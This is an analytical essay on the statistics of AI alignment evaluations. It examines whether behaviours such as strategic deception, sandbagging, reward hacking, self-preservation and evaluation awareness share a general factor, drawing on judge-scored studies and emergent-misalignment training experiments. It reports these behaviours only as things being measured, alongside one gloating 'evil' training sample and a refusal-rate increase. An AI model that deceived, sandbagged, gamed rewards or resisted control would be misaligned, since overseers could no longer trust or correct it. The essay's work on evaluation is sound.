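The strongest analysis needs a planned design in which each model answers under several templates, on several occasions, and several judges mark the results. Generalizability theory, developed by Lee Cronbach and colleagues, splits the variance of such scores among models, templates, occasions, judges and their combinations. When Hardy and colleagues applied it to leaderboard scores, differences in difficulty between benchmarks accounted for 43% of the variance, the person or organisation that submitted the model for 9%, the architecture for 4% and the type of tuning for 2%. Combinations of these factors accounted for most of the rest.

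Splitting variance shows how reliable one score is. Explaining a correlation between two traits requires the multivariate version, which splits their covariance in the same way. Let the judge's 30% in the worked example consist of 20% that is peculiar to the judge and 10% that is peculiar to the template, both affecting honesty and harmlessness equally. The researcher can then compare pairs of scores that have different things in common:

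| What the honesty and harmlessness scores share | Covariance |
|---|---|
| Judge and template | 0.40 |
| Judge only | 0.30 |
| Template only | 0.20 |
| Neither | 0.10 |

The last row is the covariance of the traits. Subtracting it from the second row gives the judge's contribution, 0.20, and subtracting it from the third gives the template's, 0.10. If the first row exceeded the sum of the trait, judge and template parts, some judges would be reacting differently to particular templates. Dividing the trait covariance by the trait share, 0.10 / 0.50, recovers the true correlation of 0.2. The same method applies to occasions. A single event, such as a temporary fault at the provider, may affect all the scores from one run, and comparing them with scores from different runs shows how much such events add to the covariance.

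Once the components are known, the researcher can work out what a different design would have found. For averages over several judges and templates,

covariance = trait part + judge part / number of judges + template part / number of templates + noise part / number of runs

The noise part is zero here because the two traits are measured on separate responses. If the total number of responses stays the same, using four judges instead of one would lower the observed correlation from 0.40 to 0.29, and also using four templates would lower it to 0.23. Collecting four times as many responses instead, with one judge and one template, would raise it to 0.47.

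Estimates of these components have large errors when there are few judges, since four judges provide only four examples of how judges differ. The calculation also treats the judges as a random sample of all possible judges. A bias shared by every language model in the panel counts as trait, as it does in the simpler matrix.

### Measurement invariance

All of these models assume that the instrument works in the same way for every language model. Tests of measurement invariance check this between groups, such as two developers' models. For each item in group g, write

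x = τ(g) + λ(g) · T + noise

where τ is the score that the item gives at an average level of the trait and λ is how steeply the score rises with the trait. The researcher first fits the model to both groups with separate values, then forces the λs to be equal, then the τs, and looks at whether the fit gets clearly worse at any step. Unequal λs mean that the item reflects the trait more strongly in one group. Unequal τs mean that two models with the same honesty get different honesty scores because of who made them.

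Unequal intercepts (τ) can create a correlation. Suppose honesty and harmlessness are unrelated within each of two equally large groups of models, and the judge adds one standard deviation to both scores of every model in the second group. The formula for mixtures of groups then gives a correlation of 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.2 between the scores in the whole sample.

The test finds such a bonus only if it is uneven across items. When the judge favours one developer's long answers but not its short ones, the τs of some items will differ and the model will fit worse. When the judge favours all of the developer's answers by the same amount, the difference is included in the trait estimate, and this developer's models appear more honest. A judge that likes a developer's house style would produce this kind of even bonus. To find it, an evaluator has to go back to the responses, for instance by rewriting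 one developer's answers in another's style and having the judge mark both versions.

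## Is there a general factor of alignment?

Petrova and Burden concluded from the correlations they found between behaviours that alignment is a single property, comparable to the general factor that psychologists find in human mental tests. They suggest that, if that is right, evaluators could test a few behaviours instead of dozens, and training a model in one behaviour might improve the rest. But they used the same judge to measure every behaviour, so the correlations may come partly from the judge.

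### 37 behaviours under one judge

Each of the 904 scenarios tempts or pushes a model to misbehave, often over several turns. In one, a user wants help polishing a pitch for a business that loses $90 on every customer, and cites experience with famous investors when the model objects. People wrote some scenarios by hand and reviewed others that automated tools had generated. Each scenario lists desired and undesired behaviours. The judge, Claude Opus 4.5, decided which behaviours occurred and gave a mark from 1 to 5. The 24 models came from nine developers, and the models' average marks ranged from 2.92 for Mistral Large 3 to 4.66 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

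Petrova and Burden averaged the marks for each behaviour and ran a principal component analysis on the 37 averages. About 95% of the 666 correlations between behaviours were positive, with a mean of 0.54. The first component captured 60.2% of the variance and the second 7.8%. The first eigenvalue was 22.28, whereas only 5% of first eigenvalues in random data exceed 5.34.

Allowing for a correlation of 0.7 between models from the same developer would raise that threshold to about 8. The result is still far above it, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

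Petrova and Burden also cite a Cronbach's alpha of 0.978 as a separate sign that the structure is robust. It adds almost no evidence, because 37 scores with a mean correlation of 0.54 have an alpha of about 0.98 whatever caused the correlation. The large first component follows from the same mean correlation.

Some of the 37 behaviours are near duplicates. The list includes both "privacy" and "privacy protection", two kinds of long-horizon sabotage, and deception under three names. These duplicates make the first component larger but don't fully explain it, since the highest correlation, 0.936, was between refusing to deceive and resisting a gradual escalation of inappropriate requests, which are not obviously the same behaviour.

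A behaviour's loading is its correlation with the first component. Loadings were highest for strategic deception (0.963) and low for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance (0.232), and evaluation awareness (0.365). Nearly all models scored close to 5 on the last two, which leaves little variation to correlate with anything. The loading for resistance to prefill attacks, in which an attacker writes the opening of the model's answer, is more informative because models' scores differed by almost three points. It was only 0.493, so much of the variation in resistance seems to be separate from whatever the component measures.

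Only self-preservation had a negative loading (−0.113). With 24 models, its 95% interval runs from about −0.49 to 0.30, so the loading is too small to establish a relationship in either direction. Petrova and Burden take it to mean that well-aligned models are less self-preserving, but their example rubric implies the opposite. A model that wants people to keep a kill switch gets a 5, so a high score means little self-preservation, and a negative loading means that models that scored better on the other traits were slightly more self-preserving. If the scale actually ran in the opposite direction, self-preservation would fit the general pattern.

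### What people and the judge agreed on

To validate the judge, Petrova and Burden had five people rate each of 50 transcripts. The judge's marks correlated at 0.84 with the average human marks, and 84% were within one point of them.

Agreement on the reasons was much weaker. The raters and the judge also ticked the listed behaviours they saw. The judge's F1 against the human majority was 0.69 for desired behaviours but 0.11 for undesired ones, so the judge and the people rarely picked the same failures. Petrova and Burden suggest this could be due to unclear criteria, different readings of the conversations or a flaw in the annotation interface. A halo effect would produce a similar pattern, since a judge with a good or bad overall impression could reach the same mark as a person without noticing the same fault.

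A correlation across 50 transcripts is also weak evidence about whether the judge is biased towards particular models. With 24 models, there are about two transcripts per model, which is too few to show whether the judge gives higher scores to one developer's style.

In a second, more direct check, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro rescored about 450 transcripts, and their marks correlated with those of the main judge, Claude Opus 4.5, at 0.77 and 0.72. Claude Opus 4.5 gave Claude models 0.34 points more than other models, but GPT-5.2 gave them 0.39 more and Gemini 0.35 more. This is good evidence that the main judge did not favour its own family. It is weaker evidence against a bias that all three judges share, such as a tendency to give higher marks to careful, well-organised refusals. The rescored transcripts are about 2% of the total, and Petrova and Burden did not use the other judges' marks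 to recompute the correlations between behaviours.

### 33 evaluations from many sources

Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) asked the same question with evaluations that different groups had built. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* compares 13 OpenAI models, from o3 to GPT-5.5, on 33 evaluations, some public and some internal to OpenAI. They cover deception, reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a task's scoring), sycophancy, factual accuracy and health advice, among other things. The evaluations differ in format and grading procedure, but the paper does not list the judge for each one, so some may share a judge.

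They reversed scores where necessary so that higher was always better, then computed the rank correlation for each pair of evaluations. The mean correlation was 0.107. To see what chance would produce, they shuffled each evaluation's scores among the models 10,000 times, and 95% of the shuffled means fell between −0.019 and 0.029. The first principal component explained 28.2% of the variance, compared with 15.3% to 20.8% in the shuffled data.

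Shuffling treats the 13 models as unrelated, although several are versions of one another. Correcting for this would still leave the mean correlation larger than chance would explain, since even with the equivalent of only five independent models, chance would rarely push the mean beyond about 0.04. The evidence from the first component is weaker. If the 13 models are equivalent to fewer than about eight independent ones, the formula for the largest chance eigenvalue implies that a 28.2% share of the variance would not be unusual by chance.

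The component also doesn't look much like a general factor. If all 33 evaluations contributed to it equally and in the same direction, a component of that size would imply a mean correlation between evaluations of about 0.26, more than twice what the researchers found, so some evaluations must contribute little or in the opposite direction. The component still has some predictive value. When the researchers predicted the models' order on each evaluation using the component from the other 32, the predictions correlated with the actual order at 0.288 on average.

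| Study | Models | Measures | Mean correlation | First component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petrova and Burden | 24 from nine developers | 37 behaviours, one judge and scale | 0.54 | 60.2% |
| Jagadeesh and colleagues | 13 from OpenAI | 33 evaluations, various graders | 0.107 | 28.2% |

The shared judge may not explain the whole gap, because the studies also differ in their samples. A sample of OpenAI models would not show any correlation that arises because some developers do more alignment training than others. But the 53 models in Desai and colleagues' study came from many developers, and separately built safety benchmarks still often agreed only weakly, even when they shared a label. A wide range of developers is therefore not enough to produce the unity that Petrova and Burden found.

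A general factor could still exist even if evaluations agree only weakly. In the OpenAI data, two evaluations of reward hacking, EvilGenie and School of Reward Hacks, did not correlate strongly with each other. Measures this inconsistent would also make any correlation between traits look weaker than it is.

Other single instruments also tend to produce one dominant factor. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) reports a factor analysis of MultiJail, a set of harmful requests in several languages, in which the first eigenvalue was 7.4 times the second. The ratio in Petrova and Burden's data was 7.7. One dimension is less surprising in MultiJail because it tests only refusal, but the similarity shows that such a ratio is a poor guide to how broad a range of traits a test measures.

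### Five explanations for the factor

Petrova and Burden favour the explanation that the correlations come from a real disposition, something inside a model that makes it behave well or badly in many situations. If so, the correlations should persist when the judge, format or sample changes. So far they have persisted, but they are much weaker. If the disposition exists, a general score could predict failures that nobody has tested for, and training on one behaviour should help with others.

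Capability is the next candidate explanation, since it correlates at 0.72 with Petrova and Burden's general factor. If capability is related to each behaviour only through that factor, holding capability fixed would lower the mean correlation between behaviours from 0.54 to about 0.36. The 0.72 is imprecise because it comes from only 19 models. Its 95% interval runs from 0.39 to 0.88, which would put the remaining mean correlation anywhere from 0.50 down to 0.20. Capability probably explains a good part of the factor, but not all of it.

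Jagadeesh and colleagues controlled for capability directly, using the models' results on science questions, competition mathematics and programming. The mean correlation fell from 0.107 to 0.063, still above the range expected by chance, and the first component's share of the variance hardly changed. In Desai and colleagues' data, rankings on ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe-behaviour benchmarks correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with one another.

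Capability can affect the scores in two ways. A more capable model may behave better because it understands the consequences of what it is asked to do. Petrova and Burden's rubric also rewards capability directly, because it reserves a 5 for responses that show a clear understanding of the alignment concern. If capability were the whole explanation, alignment scores would rise with each stronger generation of models even if their dispositions did not improve, and a capable model with bad intentions could score well.

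Petrova and Burden themselves raise a third possibility, that developers train many behaviours at once. Their published averages fit this well. Differences between developers account for about 85% of the variance in the 24 overall scores, whereas differences between random groups of the same sizes would account for about 35%. All three Anthropic models scored at least 4.33, and all three Mistral models scored 3.16 or less. Developers also differ in their strengths. OpenAI's models did best on robustness and corrigibility (accepting human correction and control) and worst on honesty, while Anthropic's did best on safety and worst on robustness.

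Developers also differ in capability, data and house style, so alignment training does not account for all of the 85%. If joint training is the main cause, a short test would work for current models but not for models from a developer that trained only for harmlessness.

The shared judge and scale could also be responsible for the correlations. Judge bias alone could produce a mean correlation of 0.54 only if it accounted for about 54% of the variance in a typical behaviour score. That seems too high given how well the judge agreed with people and with other judges, but a smaller contribution is likely. The common scale describes a 5 as a response that handles the concern well "while remaining helpful and respectful", so tact can raise the score for every behaviour. The self-preservation scores are some evidence against a strong bias, because a judge that favoured certain models should have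 raised their scores there too. To the extent that the judge is responsible for the factor, we can't use it to predict how the models would behave or how training would transfer.

Finally, models may recognise that they are being tested. Petrova and Burden had people rate 100 of the scenarios for realism, and the average was 4.10 out of 5, but these ratings don't show whether the scenarios seemed real to the models. Evaluation awareness is one of the 37 behaviours, but its score measures how a model acts when it knows about a test, not how often it notices one. OpenAI's study of how models respect warnings found that recognising a test does not necessarily improve behaviour. If recognition did explain the factor, the factor would exist only in tests, and a high score would not predict behaviour in real use.

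### Changing one trait and measuring the others

Experiments that train a model can avoid several of these problems because they compare the same model before and after training. The result then can't come from the choice of developers or from a constant preference for one model's style.

The best-known examples concern emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave much more widely. In the original experiment, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code, and it began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Nothing in the training data concerned those questions, so a common cause is the natural explanation.

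Much of this work scores traits with prompts built on one template. In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026), Su, Zhou and colleagues trained two small models on answers written in the voice of an evil, a sycophantic or a hallucinating assistant. One judge, GPT-4.1-mini, scored each trait from 0 to 100, using prompts that differed only in the trait's name and definition. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) also uses one prompt layout to elicit four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous), with a separate judge prompt for each.

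Models that Su and colleagues trained on evil answers about health also gave evil answers about careers and car maintenance. This is transfer across topics rather than traits, since the comparison scored each model on the trait it had been trained to show. The training answers also had a strong voice. In one, the assistant gloats over the user's sore ankle and hopes it gets worse. A model that learns to talk this way will sound evil on any subject. A second measure, a misalignment score, rose too, but Su and colleagues got it by prompting the same judge to rate how evil the model is, so the two measures are nearly the same.

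Training on merely incorrect advice produced almost no misalignment in their models. Jagadeesh and colleagues found the opposite when they trained an OpenAI model to give bad medical advice. Its score fell by 0.36 on a general misalignment test and by 0.46 on a set of alignment questions, on scales from 0 to 1. The models, data and scoring all differed, so it is unclear which explains the disagreement.

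Small features of the training data can also matter. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few well-behaved examples at first seemed to undo misalignment almost immediately. Most of this effect came from a difference in response length between the training sets. With lengths equalised, the models could be misaligned and then realigned repeatedly.

The most careful measurement across traits comes from Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They trained eight open-weight models on each of 13 narrow data sets, which gave 104 trained models, and tested eight behaviours with a separate rubric for each. They left out test items on the same subject as the training data. For all but one of the data sets, they also trained a control on the same prompts with good answers. They reported the change in each behaviour as a share of the room it had to get worse:

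shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

A behaviour that rises from 20% to 60% of responses has a shift of 0.5. Two judges from different developers scored everything, and their average shifts for any one model differed by at most 0.03. The controls barely changed, so the test prompts alone did not cause the misbehaviour.

Several behaviours usually got worse together, as we would expect if they had a common cause. The usual measure of emergent misalignment is the share of bad answers to eight general questions. Across the 104 trained models, this share correlated at 0.84 with the average shift over all the behaviours.

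But the behaviours did not move in fixed proportions. The same rate left 40.5% of the variance in the models' profiles unexplained. Some of that variance is noise, and a number chosen to fit the profiles would explain more. Among pairs of trained models with identical rates, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. Gemma-4-31B had an average deception shift of 0.425, while none of its other seven shifts exceeded 0.07. One general factor would produce that pattern only if the other behaviours hardly depended on it.

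Deception is also hard to score. The judges' agreement with a human annotator on deception, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement), was only 0.44 and 0.36, compared with about 0.6 on average. Gemma-4-31B's responses counted as deceptive 70% of the time before training, so a shift of 0.425 is a rise of only about 13 percentage points. The rubric may therefore explain some of deception's apparent independence.

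### Training for good behaviour

Jagadeesh and colleagues tried the reverse of emergent misalignment. They used reinforcement learning, in which a grader rewards a model for good answers, and devoted 5% of the training data to conversations that tested 15 beneficial traits such as truthfulness and fairness. Compared with a model given the same amount of ordinary training, the new model did better on 44 of 53 separate evaluations, by 9.1 percentage points on average. When the 5% consisted only of health conversations, the model still improved on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health.

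This is stronger evidence for a common cause than the experiments scored with a single template, because many researchers built the evaluations independently. The reward also mattered, since training on the same conversations with a reward for general helpfulness produced no significant improvement on the ten evaluations checked.

However, the researchers rewarded many traits together, possibly including both honesty and harmlessness. The transfer from health to programming therefore shows that good behaviour carries over to new subjects, but not that honesty carries over to harmlessness.

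Two side effects complicate the result further. The new model refused more often on the alignment evaluations (23.9% of the time, up from 13.2%), although it still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations when the researchers counted only prompts that neither model refused. It also became more capable, gaining 4.7 points on a test of graduate-level science and 7.1 on a programming benchmark. Jagadeesh and colleagues present these gains as reassurance that alignment training does not harm capability. But greater capability could have raised some of the alignment scores, which makes it harder to tell whether the result reflects a general factor of alignment.

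They also checked whether the model had merely learned to behave well in tests. Sixteen of the 53 evaluations used data from real conversations, and the model improved on 14 of them. The average gain across the 16 was 3.6 points, which implies about 11.5 points on the other 37. The real conversations may have left less room for improvement, or the model may have gained more on the other evaluations because it recognized them as tests. Since it also improved on real data, recognizing tests probably doesn't explain all of the improvement.

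### A decisive re-analysis

Nobody seems to have repeated Petrova and Burden's study with different judges. Doing so would need no new conversations if they still have the transcripts, of which there should be 21,696 (904 × 24).

The first step is to rescore the transcripts with a different judge for each of the six trait categories (honesty, safety, non-manipulation, robustness, corrigibility and scheming), because it is impossible to find 37 judges with unrelated biases, one for each trait. The judges should include both frontier and open-weight models. Using one new judge per category would take 21,696 calls, and the new scores could be compared with the originals to check agreement on each trait. Having all six judges score everything would take about 130,000 calls and show which judges share a bias. The new rubrics should cover only the behaviour in question and give no credit for tact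 or helpfulness.

Next, the analyst should remove the effect of capability by regressing each category score on a capability index built from tests that need no judge, such as mathematics problems with a known answer. Five of the 24 models had no capability score in the original study and would need one. Since capability may really improve behaviour, the correlations are worth reporting both before and after this step.

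The last step is to compare models only with others from the same developer, by subtracting the developer's average from each score. This removes everything a developer's models have in common, including much of their house style. But three developers have only one model each and drop out, and the other 21 models, from six developers, give only 15 independent comparisons. With that few, chance correlations between two categories would have a standard deviation of about 0.26.

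Categories are again better than single behaviours, because a behaviour has about 24 scenarios on average and the noise in its score could be larger than the differences between one developer's models. Adding the models that these developers have released since the original study would help most.

The explanations predict different results:

| Main cause of the correlations | A different judge for each trait | Capability removed | Within developers |
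|---|---|---|---|
| A real disposition | Remain | Remain | Remain |
| Capability | Remain | Mostly disappear | Remain until capability is removed |
| Developers training many behaviours at once | Remain | Partly remain | Shrink |
| Shared judge and scale | Mostly disappear | Remain | Partly remain |
| Recognition of tests | Remain | May shrink | May shrink |

The causes probably act together, so how far the correlations fall in each test is more informative than whether they vanish. If changing judges lowered the mean correlation between categories only slightly, after adjusting for how well the judges agree on each category, the shared judge would explain little of the correlation. If the mean correlation fell to the level in OpenAI's data, most of the apparent general factor would have come from the instrument.

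Two of the rows need new experiments. If a model responds differently because it suspects a test, rescoring its responses cannot correct for that, so someone would have to run more realistic versions of the same scenarios. Correlations that remain among models from the same developer could still come from joint training, if each new release gets more of every kind of alignment training than the last. To distinguish this from a shared underlying disposition, a researcher could train one copy of a model with rewards only for honesty, then have a judge not used in the training score its harmlessness. Rewarding a second copy only for harmlessness and scoring its honesty would show whether training either trait affects the other.
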